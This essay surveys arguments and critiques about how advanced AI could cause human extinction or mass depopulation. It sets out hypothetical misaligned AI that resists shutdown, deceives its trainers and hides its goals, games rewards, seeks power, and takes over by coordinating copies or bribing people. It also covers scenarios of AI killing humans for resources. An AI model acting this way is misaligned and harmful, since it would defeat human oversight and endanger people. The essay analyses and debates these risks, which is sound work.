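# How Advanced AI Could Cause Human Extinction or Mass Depopulation: The Arguments and Their Critics

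## Extinction, depopulation and loss of control

Researchers and essayists have put forward several arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or leave far fewer people alive than today. In some, an AI system pursues goals of its own. In others, the AI does what its owners want, and the danger comes from the owners, who may be terrorists, governments at war, or rulers who no longer need workers, soldiers or allies. These arguments rest on different premises, so a person can accept one and reject the rest.

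The claim became widely known on 30 May 2023, when the non-profit Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories agreed that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies, but not Meta's leaders. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology among the signatories.

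Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such worries only in private. He and his colleagues kept it to 22 words so that people who disagreed about the nature of the danger, or about the remedy, could still sign. As a result, the signatories endorsed a claim about an outcome without committing themselves to any account of how it would come about. Many people respond to such warnings by asking how it would happen, and Critch and Tsimerman (2025) try to give them a range of answers in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. Readers need to know which outcome is meant before they can judge those answers, because writers on AI risk often discuss several at once.

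### Outcomes that fall short of extinction

Extinction means the death of every human being. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the word in this strict sense, so a catastrophe that killed billions would not count if anyone survived.

Depopulation is a fall in the human population by a large fraction, through deaths or fewer births, that leaves some people alive. There is no agreed threshold for how large the fraction must be, though researchers have set thresholds for other dangers. In climate research, *Climate Endgame* (Kemp et al., 2022) defines global catastrophic risk as the chance of losing a quarter of the world's population, together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. A population can lose far more than a quarter of its people without going extinct. Epidemics that arrived with European colonists killed an estimated 90% of the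 indigenous population of the Americas, according to research reviewed in *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), but indigenous peoples still live there.

Civilisational collapse is a large and lasting loss of the organisation, technology and economic capacity that today's global civilisation depends on. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* defines societal collapse in more everyday terms, as a steep decline in a society's capacity to provide things like food, housing and security. If electricity grids and shipping failed everywhere for decades, industrial states would probably break up and a great many people would die. But a community that grows its own food and never relied on the grid could survive, and might still run its own affairs even if its members were poor.

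Disempowerment is a lasting loss of human influence over the course of events, and people can suffer it while alive and even prosperous. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, a war leaves AI systems in charge of the surviving humans, whose lives the systems make pleasant and entertaining. Everyone eventually dies, but only after the AI systems build an economy that needs no human labour and then start using living things, including humans, as fuel and building material. The loss of control would not have killed them without these later events.

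Much of the literature groups these outcomes under existential risk. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins note that the term covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth and the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential, which includes a collapse without recovery and some dystopias. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* likewise covers both extinction and drastic limits on human influence over the long-run future. One argument on the list is roughly that humans control the world, and have driven other species extinct, mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. Once AI surpasses those abilities, the argument continues, people will no longer decide what happens in the long run, and most of what could have made the future good will be lost. This could happen without anyone being killed, so showing that extinction is likely requires a further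 reason to think that the AI systems in control would kill people or let them die.

### General intelligence, superintelligence and misalignment

Most of the arguments concern systems more capable than the chatbots people knew in 2023. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, though usage varies. Roose describes it as AI that can match or exceed human performance at a wide variety of tasks. In their scenarios, Critch and Tsimerman use a much stricter definition, reserving the term for systems that are superhuman in every area of essential economic work. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A system could in principle qualify as AGI and still fall well short of superintelligence.

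A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. It need not be conscious or hostile. Developers may specify an objective that leaves out something they care about, or the system may learn a different objective in training from the one they had in mind. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that resources and continued operation could then become instrumental goals, meaning that they are useful to the system whatever its final goal is. They add that this does not mean every capable AI must seek power or resist intervention. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe the scenario most directly linked to extinction, in which a highly capable system treats human oversight as an obstacle, gets round it, and then alters the Earth's environment on a large scale because it is indifferent to whether humans survive. AI takeover is the usual term for AI systems gaining control of the world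 against the will of humans.

Some of the arguments do not require a misaligned system, since a terrorist or a dictator would be better served by an obedient one. Some do not require superintelligence either, because a narrower system can matter a great deal if enough institutions depend on it or if someone connects it to the right equipment. Sienicki and Sienicki accept this but caution that it does not show that current or moderately capable systems could cause extinction or anything comparably permanent.

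### Whose intent lies behind the killing

Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, classify cases of omnicide, the killing of all or almost all humans. "Almost all" matters here, because it lets the word cover an extreme depopulation as well as an extinction. Their decision tree begins by asking whether an intent to kill underlies the event. If so, they ask who holds the intent. The result is five categories, each of which they illustrate with a scenario:

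1. Nobody intends to kill. An economy run by and for machines displaces farming, and most people starve.
2. States intend it. Automated armies escalate border clashes into a global war.
3. Institutions intend it. A robotics company in armed conflict with governments releases a pathogen.
4. Individuals intend it. Small groups plan a worldwide attack and rehearse it in simulations.
5. AI itself intends it, and no human does.

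Any omnicide involving AI falls into at least one of these categories. If a case fits more than one, Critch and Tsimerman assign it to the earliest. A war that governments start and machines fight to the end therefore falls under the category for states, no matter how little control humans have by then.

They also borrow the doctrine of transferred intent from criminal law. If someone means to kill only some people and almost everyone dies as a result, they classify the whole event as intentional. They classify the robotics company scenario as intentional omnicide by an institution, even though the company hopes to use its private vaccine as a bargaining chip. Sorting the scenarios still takes some judgement, even with these rules. In the scenario they label unintentional, machines kill human protesters as pests, although most of the deaths come from hunger and other side effects of the machine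 economy.

Sienicki and Sienicki divide the subject differently, into autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure, and competition that pushes developers to deploy unsafe systems. The last two would often both fall under Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional category, even though a careless company and a race between careful companies call for different remedies.

Critch and Tsimerman deliberately restrict the tree to people being killed and leave out extinction through infertility or falling birth rates. They reason that killings are more abrupt and so arguably more urgent to avert, and they apologise in case the omission is "a conceptual or moral failing". A population could still die out or shrink without omnicide if people had no children or far fewer of them.

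### From a disaster to an extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki address how many people a disaster would kill, which cannot be determined from whose intent started it. They lay out a chain of events that anyone arguing for a catastrophic route to extinction has to explain.

A cascading failure involving AI begins with a hazard such as a misaligned system, a malicious user or a bad decision about deployment. The hazard must have real-world consequences that spread. Electricity supports communications, communications support logistics, and logistics deliver food and medicine, so a failure in one sector can spread to the next. A failure can also prolong itself, as when a communications outage delays the repairs that would end it. But the spread is not automatic, because backup systems, alternative suppliers and emergency procedures are designed to stop it.

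Attempts to intervene must then fail. If the response depends on human judgement, someone has to recognise the problem in time and have a workable way to stop it. Switching off a single machine is often enough, but it may do little if copies are running elsewhere or if people and other systems have already acted on the machine's output.

A catastrophe could kill most of humanity without causing extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins write that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across the very wide range of environments in which humans live, and leave any remaining people unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Humanity's ability to learn about the threat and respond to it would also have to prove insufficient. Survivors can rebuild after a collapse, and a population can grow back, but extinction is irreversible.

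Sienicki and Sienicki stress that the chain is illustrative. Steps can happen together, and some routes skip one. Permanent disempowerment may involve no disaster, as people gradually hand over decisions until they have no realistic way of taking them back. They insist that each step needs its own evidence. For example, research showing that failures cascade through power networks supports the claim that damage would spread, but not the claim that nobody would be left.

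A little probability theory makes the point sharper. Let *C* be a particular AI-related catastrophe, and let *Q* be the chance that humanity avoids extinction given that *C* happens. Applied to extinction alone, the accounting that Sienicki and Sienicki use is

P(extinction) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(extinction without *C*).

They give no numbers, so the ones here are invented. If the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and humanity has a 99% chance of surviving it, this route contributes a 0.1% chance of extinction. If the chance of survival is only 50%, it contributes 5%. Two people who agree on how likely the catastrophe is can therefore differ fiftyfold on the chance that it causes extinction. The last term covers every route that avoids *C*, including slow ones such as a long decline in births.

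The formula does not assume that safeguards fail independently, and adding that assumption would be a mistake. For example, an emergency service and a monitoring system may look like separate barriers but depend on the same communications network.

Put together, the decision tree and the chain yield four questions for any argument that AI could cause extinction or mass depopulation:

1. **Who or what acts?** It may be an AI system, a state, a company, a small group, or a whole economy in which nobody is really deciding.
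2. **Why?** An actor may want people dead, may want something else that kills them, or may simply have stopped having a reason to keep them alive.
3. **By what means?** There has to be a physical or economic process that reaches the people who are supposed to die, or that prevents births, and something has to explain why attempts to stop it fail.
4. **Why does nobody survive or recover?** For an argument about depopulation the standard is lower. It has to explain why numbers fall so far, and why they stay low if the loss is meant to last.

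A piece of evidence often bears on only one of these questions. If an experiment showed that an AI model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, it would help answer the third question. It would leave open whether anyone would want to release the pathogen and whether the pathogen would reach isolated communities.

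## A misaligned AI takes control

The best-known argument that AI could kill everyone concerns a system that pursues goals its developers never intended and becomes too powerful for people to stop. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought this argument to a wide audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks it into explicit premises so that people can dispute them one at a time. The most confident version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president.

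The versions differ in their details, but four premises run through them:

1. People will build highly capable AI systems that pursue goals.
2. Training will not reliably give those systems the goals their developers intend.
3. Resources and continued operation help with most goals, so many of these systems will seek power.
4. Such systems, alone or together, will become able to overpower human resistance.

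If all four are true, the likely result is an AI takeover, though not necessarily extinction.

Carlsmith gives the most exact description of the kind of system he means. It outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It also makes plans and carries them out, and it understands the world well enough to work out what it would gain from more computing power or from stopping people who try to turn it off. He asks how likely it is that such systems will be feasible by 2070, that people will have strong incentives to build them, and that some of them, once deployed, will seek power in unintended ways and do more than a trillion dollars of damage. Then he asks whether this power-seeking would grow until nearly all of humanity had permanently lost power.

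He singles out power-seeking because it makes a failure hard to clean up. A capable system that wanted to keep its power would work against the people trying to contain it, whereas nuclear contamination spreads without a plan and doesn't resist containment.

### How sure the proponents are

Much of the difference in confidence comes from multiplying the probabilities of the premises. If, for example, someone gives each of the four premises a 95% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 81%. At 50% each, it is about 6%, so a reader can find every step plausible and still think the conclusion improbable.

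Carlsmith is near the low end. He put the risk at about 5% by 2070 when he published, and raised his estimate to above 10% a year later. Yudkowsky and Soares are near the high end. They expect a superintelligence to beat humanity as easily as modern chess programs beat the best human players. According to *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (Hiscott, 2025), they see losing control as the default outcome of building superhuman AI, and the only easy prediction anyone can make about it. MIRI's research leadership would put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively and soon.

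Bostrom's position is harder to turn into a number because it sets out a requirement for safety without estimating how likely developers are to meet it. In a 2015 talk that Carlsmith quotes, he warned against assuming that people could contain a superintelligence forever, and concluded that it would have to share human values to be safe.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, took Yudkowsky and Soares's book seriously but called its thesis unproven because it depends on three questions the book leaves unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

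### Building systems that pursue goals

Carlsmith thinks the strongest reason to expect goal-pursuing systems is that they are useful. Running a company, designing an experiment or winning an election all involve choosing actions for their results, based on some understanding of how the world works. If a system cannot do this, a person has to work out the strategy. He adds that goal-pursuing systems might also be the most efficient to train, or that goal pursuit might appear as a by-product when developers train a system hard enough on some other task. MIRI makes the stronger claim that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour.

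Dividing work among several AI programs would not necessarily avoid creating a system that pursues a goal. Carlsmith imagines a company that replaces its chief executive with several narrow programs. One proposes plans, another predicts their effect on earnings, another estimates whether a panel of human judges would call them legal and ethical, and another breaks the chosen plan into tasks. Together they pursue higher earnings, even though no single program does. But he also thinks people have a poor record of inferring that AI will need an ability for a task because humans need it.

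*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, written by Katja Grace for AI Impacts in 2022, gives the fullest set of objections. Grace thinks the argument conflates different kinds of goal-directedness. The kind that leads most directly to disaster is utility maximisation, in which an agent scores every possible outcome on one scale and always takes the action with the best expected score. No physical system can fully do this, because the calculation is intractable. Real systems lie somewhere between a thermostat and that ideal. Grace thinks there may be many useful systems that reliably push towards some result without searching for strange new ways to achieve it. Such a system might try to make Walmart profitable by forecasting and planning as a competent executive would, and never consider inventing a technology to manipulate everyone's brains.

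She also doubts that the market would favour AI systems that closely approximate a utility maximiser. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways. If these AI systems tend to do damage, buyers have a reason to want safer ones, though probably not as safe as would be best for everyone else.

Some researchers expect systems to drift towards maximising anyway, because an agent with inconsistent preferences does worse by its own standards than it could and so has a reason to make them consistent. Grace answers with the example of an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a conflict and decides to value oranges and pears equally, but its preferences are still circular. She suspects that such useless corrections are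 rarer than useful ones, but nobody has shown that the drift is fast enough to matter.

Part of Grace's case is out of date. She sketched a future in which customers mostly wanted systems like the text and image generators of 2022 and companies had no trouble avoiding agents. MIRI observes that the leading AI companies are explicitly trying to build goal-oriented behaviour into their models, so the premise looks strong if it only means that people will build systems that plan and act. Her remaining objection concerns how strongly those systems will pursue goals. A system can plan a long piece of work without being disposed to take every opportunity that would help, and the later premises require something closer to that disposition.

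### Ending up with the wrong goals

When a developer wants a system to do something that is hard to define, such as run a hospital well, in practice the developer rewards something measurable that usually goes along with it. The system can then earn the reward without doing what the developer wanted, a problem researchers call reward mis-specification. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he had asked for and then could not eat. In one experiment, an agent rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw none.

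Training can also give an AI the wrong goal even when the reward is correct. An agent trained to open chests with keys, in an environment where keys were scarce, could do well by valuing keys for their own sake. When researchers gave such an agent plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training but not afterwards.

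Both cases come from David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, who reviews them to argue that they prove much less than people think. Holden Karnofsky adds, in *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity?*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that people sometimes misjudge an AI's work during training. They will then penalise some true answers and reward some that merely fool them, so a system trained by trial and error can learn that deceiving its judges brings reward. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists situational awareness as one of the argument's preconditions. A system has it if it knows that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. Such a system could behave well when tested for reasons that stop applying later.

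Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that some misalignment is likely, but misalignment need not be deadly. An AI that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned without killing anyone. The argument for an AI takeover requires systems that care far too little about human disempowerment, or that care so much about something else that it outweighs disempowerment. He thinks the standard examples fall far short of this, since many come from very simple programs that could not have understood what their designers wanted.

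Thorstad argues that modern language models do not need their designers to spell out every exception to an instruction. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, once imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours because its only instruction is to cure cancer as fast as possible. Thorstad put the case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, and asked whether it would infect all humans to speed up the research. The model refused and gave the obvious moral reasons.

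Grace also argues that an AI's values could differ somewhat from human values and still be safe. Humans differ from one another in their values, and most people do not regard a future shaped by somebody else's values as a catastrophe. Yudkowsky has argued that human values are fragile because removing a single one, such as our dislike of boredom, would make the ideal future worthless. Grace compares this to saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. That is true, but programs that learn to generate faces from many examples almost never leave off the nose. Someone listing human values from memory might omit one entirely, but a system that learns them from many examples is unlikely to.

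I would expect a defender of the argument to reply that Thorstad tested the wrong thing.

A chat reply shows that the model can give the answer people want to hear, but a system hiding its goals could do the same. Thorstad grants that a system set on disempowering humanity would be unlikely to announce its plans. Grace makes the same exception for cases where training accidentally produces a system that only pretends to share its developers' goals. Its real goals could then be almost anything, she writes, and the comparison with faces no longer helps. A commenter on her post added that anyone can check a generated face by looking at it, but that it is much harder to test whether a system has learned the right values. These replies show that good behaviour in conversation is weak evidence of a system's goals, but not that hidden goals are common, and the premise depends on how common they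 are.

### Why most goals might lead to power

Carlsmith, following Bostrom, lists five instrumental goals for an agent: staying in existence, keeping its present goals, improving its own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Bostrom claims that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such goals because they help achieve other goals. This claim is called instrumental convergence.

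An AI system can fail badly without seeking power. Carlsmith describes one that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, wrongly sends all the electricity to one of two towns. People may suffer badly, but engineers can fix the fault. The danger of a takeover would begin if the system broke into other computers to improve its calculations, or resisted the engineers. Carlsmith thinks we should expect such behaviour by default from a system that understands its situation and plans towards a bad goal. To avoid it, the system would have to consistently pass over plans that it could see would work. He says training might well produce that habit, but it seems to him delicate to get right.

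He also cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for finding them. Both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. The result is directly relevant to whether resource-seeking can arise without anyone rewarding it. But the resources were only objects in a game, and the players had no way to weigh them against anything else.

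Thorstad objects that instrumental convergence blends three claims. The weakest, which he does not dispute, is that power would help with many goals. A stronger claim is that many agents will pursue power. The argument for takeover needs the strongest claim, that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

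Some researchers have tried to close the gap with mathematics. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved the best-known results in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021). Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much it cares about the future. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)].

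Here V* is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from *s* by acting as well as possible. R(*s*) is the reward for the state it already occupies, which it can no longer affect. E is an average over the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is the ability to do well under many different goals.

They then compare states by the futures they leave open. For any assignment of rewards, they consider every way of shuffling the rewards among the states. If one state offers every pattern of futures that another does, and others too, then the first comes out ahead in at least as many shuffles as the second. Shutdown does badly in this comparison because it leads only to more shutdown. For example, if a patient agent can settle permanently in any of ten states with different rewards, and one of those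 states is shutdown, then shutdown comes out best in only one in ten shuffles.

Turner and colleagues conjectured that such agents would also tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Thorstad, who criticized these theorems in an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), replies that an agent can avoid shutdown without seeking to rule anyone. He cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's point that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, since it leaves fewer agents to deal with.

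He also proposes replacing the shutdown state with a huge network of harmless states, such as ones in which the agent counts sheep. The agent could move freely among these states but never leave the network. By the same counting argument, most agents would now choose to enter it. That would give designers an easy fix, unless a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. In that case, counting states was a poor guide to behaviour in the first place.

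His last objection, that training does not shuffle rewards at random, seems the most damaging. Someone who helps an old woman across the road could in theory have had the opposite values and robbed her. One can list any number of other crimes against her, but a longer list does not make the person more likely to commit one. That depends on how people, or AI systems, come to have their values. The theorems therefore cannot replace evidence about training, and anyone who thinks training works well has little reason to fear them.

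Carlsmith can accept much of this, because he makes an empirical claim about systems whose goals are already bad. He argues that people show restraint because they live among others of roughly equal ability, are subject to laws, and care about moral limits for their own sake. Most people would also collect a billion-dollar cheque if they only had to cross the street for it, even though they would not spend their lives trying to build a billion-dollar company. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks the claim may predict little because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give.

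Carlsmith and Grace differ mainly over whether a takeover would be easy enough to be worthwhile for an AI. Grace notes that taking over the universe would, strictly speaking, help her find romance, but would take so much effort that the idea is laughable. She accepts that a takeover would probably be easier for an advanced AI, but asks whether it would be easy enough to become the best plan for ordinary goals. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game should not leave it to gather resources for better chess. Similarly, takeover makes sense mainly for agents with distant goals, and Grace sees limited commercial demand for AI with goals that reach a hundred years ahead.

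AI agents are models that carry out long tasks by themselves with access to computers. When an agent takes unauthorised actions to finish an assigned task, that is evidence that training did not produce the intended behaviour. It supports the premise about power only if the agent sought access, resources or continued operation as a means to its goal. It is much weaker evidence that such a system could defeat a determined human response. A developer's judgement that its current model carries a low risk of misalignment applies only to that model at its present level of ability, so a more capable successor would need a fresh assessment.

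### Two routes to superior power

In Bostrom's scenario, a single AI system that far exceeds human ability takes control. Carlsmith repeats some of Bostrom's comparisons between brains and computers. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times faster. Signals in the brain travel at a few hundred metres a second, and optical signals travel about a million times faster. The skull also limits the size of a brain, whereas computers can be much larger. Bostrom imagines a system that uses such advantages to improve itself, hack software across the world, manipulate people, make money, devise weapons, and plan well enough to avoid any attempt that humans would catch.

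Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction of the argument includes an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own intelligence, becomes better at improving itself, and so on until it leaves humans far behind. Thorstad challenges this idea in another paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), and cites it as a reason to doubt that systems capable of disempowering humanity will be feasible by 2070. Grace objects that a feedback loop can be slow. Technology already helps people make better technology, and nobody concludes that technological progress will explode within days. Carlsmith puts less weight on an explosion than earlier writers did, so the objection weakens Bostrom's version of the argument more than Carlsmith's.

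In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky tries to make the case for an AI takeover without assuming superintelligence. He imagines an AI that can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. He assumes that training it takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computation used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year each. He puts this at more than a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to run more cheaply, which might increase their number to billions.

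The size of this population of AI copies depends heavily on how much more computing power it takes to train a model than to run it. If each copy needed a hundred times more computing power than Karnofsky assumes, the same hardware would support about three million. That would still be enough to staff an enormous company, but the copies would no longer be comparable in number to humans.

People could respond by switching the servers off. Karnofsky agrees that this would make things harder for the AIs, but it does not reassure him much. He compares them to a population planning a revolt that behaves itself until it has a real chance of winning. By then businesses and armed forces might depend on AI, and the systems might have human allies who held property on their behalf. His essay also assumes that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will coordinate to do it, a premise he says is adopted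 "for some weird reason". His numbers therefore support only the premise that AIs could overpower people if they tried.

Grace gives several reasons to think that intelligence brings less power than this. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The American benefits from knowledge accumulated over many generations and from institutions that let people work together. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century. So one AI somewhat cleverer than a person should not outdo a whole society. This argument is strong against a single AI that is only modestly superior to humans. It is weaker against Karnofsky's scenario, in which copies of an AI would form something like a society,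 and Grace herself guesses that AI systems will be better than humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating.

Grace's points about ownership are harder for Karnofsky to answer. AI systems may have no legal rights, and the money they make may go to their owners. Those owners will also have AI tools, so the contest may be between independent AI agents and humans with equally advanced software. Since nobody can verify what an AI agent values, customers have a reason to give important jobs to somebody else. Another reader of her post replied that if an AI beats a human, two AIs will beat a human working with an AI, and will communicate faster. That may be right for rapid work, but Grace thinks the advantage could be small for large decisions, where a person has time to consult a tool.

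She also objects that the same argument would apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from those of humanity, seek power, and can do things that no individual can, but few people expect them to end the world. Carlsmith's answer, in a footnote, is that companies still run on human abilities and human values still guide them in important ways. A company made entirely of AI systems would lack both restraints. If this is right, the argument for takeover depends much more on how far AI replaces the people inside institutions than on the fact that a powerful organisation has goals of its own.

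The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI behind this argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they contend that treating AI as a normal technology rather than as something humanlike leads to very different conclusions about how to reduce the risk of misalignment. They recommend making society more resilient and warn that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse. They describe what they consider the median outcome and do not attach probabilities to it. They also expect advanced AI to spread slowly through the economy, which the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes. Slow adoption would matter a great deal for Karnofsky's story, because misaligned systems would control less machinery and people would have longer to learn from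 smaller failures.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies that it forecasts a profound jump in capabilities. Karnofsky argues that even if adoption is slow, a single system that escaped control could multiply with little competition, because a great deal of computing power would not be in use by other AIs. Slow adoption therefore makes takeover through widespread dependence less likely, but ruling out takeover would also require good computer security.

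Other experts also disagree about whether people would have the chance to learn from smaller failures. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and two people checked a sample. On existential risk, the guests disagreed mainly about forecasts and what causes what. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how quickly capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

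LeCun expects countermeasures to follow each breakthrough, as they have in the past. If an AI tries to manipulate someone, he expects that person's own AI assistant to block the attempt like a spam filter. Karnofsky identifies a weakness in this defense when he discusses the balance of power between rival AIs. It works only if the assistants stay on their users' side, and assistants that shared the attacker's goals might help the attacker instead. Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extraordinarily complex software to stay free of errors for a century or more, with no second chance. But even if permanent control can't be guaranteed, the risk in any particular decade could be low.

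## Would an AI in control kill people?

Researchers who agree that an irreversible AI takeover would be terrible disagree widely about whether people would lose their lives as well as control of the world. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a superintelligence that cared nothing for people would kill all of them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments that a takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions, and that Soares had given the wrong reasons for expecting those deaths.

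### What an AI could gain by killing

An AI that had just taken control might still see people as a threat because they could build another superintelligence. Soares thinks this second AI might be a serious rival even if humans alone were not. He expects the first AI to find it easier to kill people than to watch all of them for secret attempts to build a competitor. Christiano finds this unconvincing for a very powerful AI. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to well below one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources for security. He takes the motive more seriously in a weak AI that is still fighting for control, because killing most people might be its easiest way to win.

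People also use land, energy and matter that an AI could use for something else. Soares points out that living things can be burned as fuel, and recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he warns that he hasn't checked the figure in years. If he is right, burning the whole biosphere would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, and an AI could do it only once. That is little compared with the energy an AI could collect by building solar collectors in space. Soares replies that an indifferent AI would take both the Sun's energy and the biosphere's, as long as harvesting the biosphere yielded more energy than it used.

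Industrial growth could kill people even if no AI had any use for their bodies or farmland. Soares imagines an AI building a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures nearly all of the Sun's light and leaves Earth to freeze. Christiano thinks rapid industrialisation is much more likely to wreck the climate first. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt adds that AI systems might boil the oceans or take the planet apart for materials. He thinks that if AIs held all the power and had no reason to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of this expansion.

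### While the machines still need people

An AI that killed everyone on the day it took control would soon lose its electricity. People run power stations, repair transmission lines, mine metals and make computer chips. Until robots can do all of this, and build and repair more robots, an AI that wants to keep running has a strong reason to keep at least some people alive.

Critch and Tsimerman include this dependence in their scenario of omnicide by AI. The AI systems win a war, but kill the survivors only once they can run an economy without humans. The scenario begins with a fairly narrow AI that produces entertainment for a social media company. The system realises that humans might switch it off, or might die in a disaster and stop supplying it with power. It bribes and frightens an employee of another company into handing over the code of an AGI, which it then asks to take over the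 internet. The war breaks out because some people accept the new rulers and others fight them. Afterwards the AI systems privately build a fleet of robots to replace the human workers.

The need for human workers is a good objection to any story in which an AI kills everyone within days of escaping control, but it is a weaker objection to the argument as a whole, because an AI could wait until it no longer needed them. The delay would help people only if they noticed the danger and could still act on it. In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario, the survivors cannot investigate what the robots are for, so they never learn that their protection is about to end.

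An AI would also need only some of the eight billion people alive, namely the workers who maintain its machines, the people who supply those workers, and perhaps some political allies. Its dependence on people therefore protects humanity from early extinction much better than it protects any particular person or the billions whose work has nothing to do with computers.

### When humans and AI would fight

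As long as people can still seriously damage an AI, the two sides could make a deal instead of fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks when they would fail to reach one. He uses the bargaining model of war, which political scientists developed to explain why wars happen even though both sides could usually do better by agreeing on terms.

In the model, A and B dispute a stock of resources worth 1 in total. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a fraction *d* of the stock. Since the winner takes whatever is left, war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A on average and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. These add up to 1 − *d*, less than the whole stock, so some division must be better for both than war. For example, if the odds are even and war would destroy a fifth of the stock, each side expects 0.4 from fighting. Any deal that gives A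 between 0.4 and 0.6 leaves neither side worse off than war would.

The deal can become impossible if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each believes it has a 70% chance, each expects 0.56 from war, and their demands add up to 1.12, which is more than the total available. Goldstein thinks mutual optimism is especially likely between humans and AI. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's test scores into its chance of winning a war. There are no past wars between humans and AI to learn from, and a biological weapon that could kill millions of people might not harm software. He also expects some people to see no reason to bargain because they assume AI will always be a docile servant.

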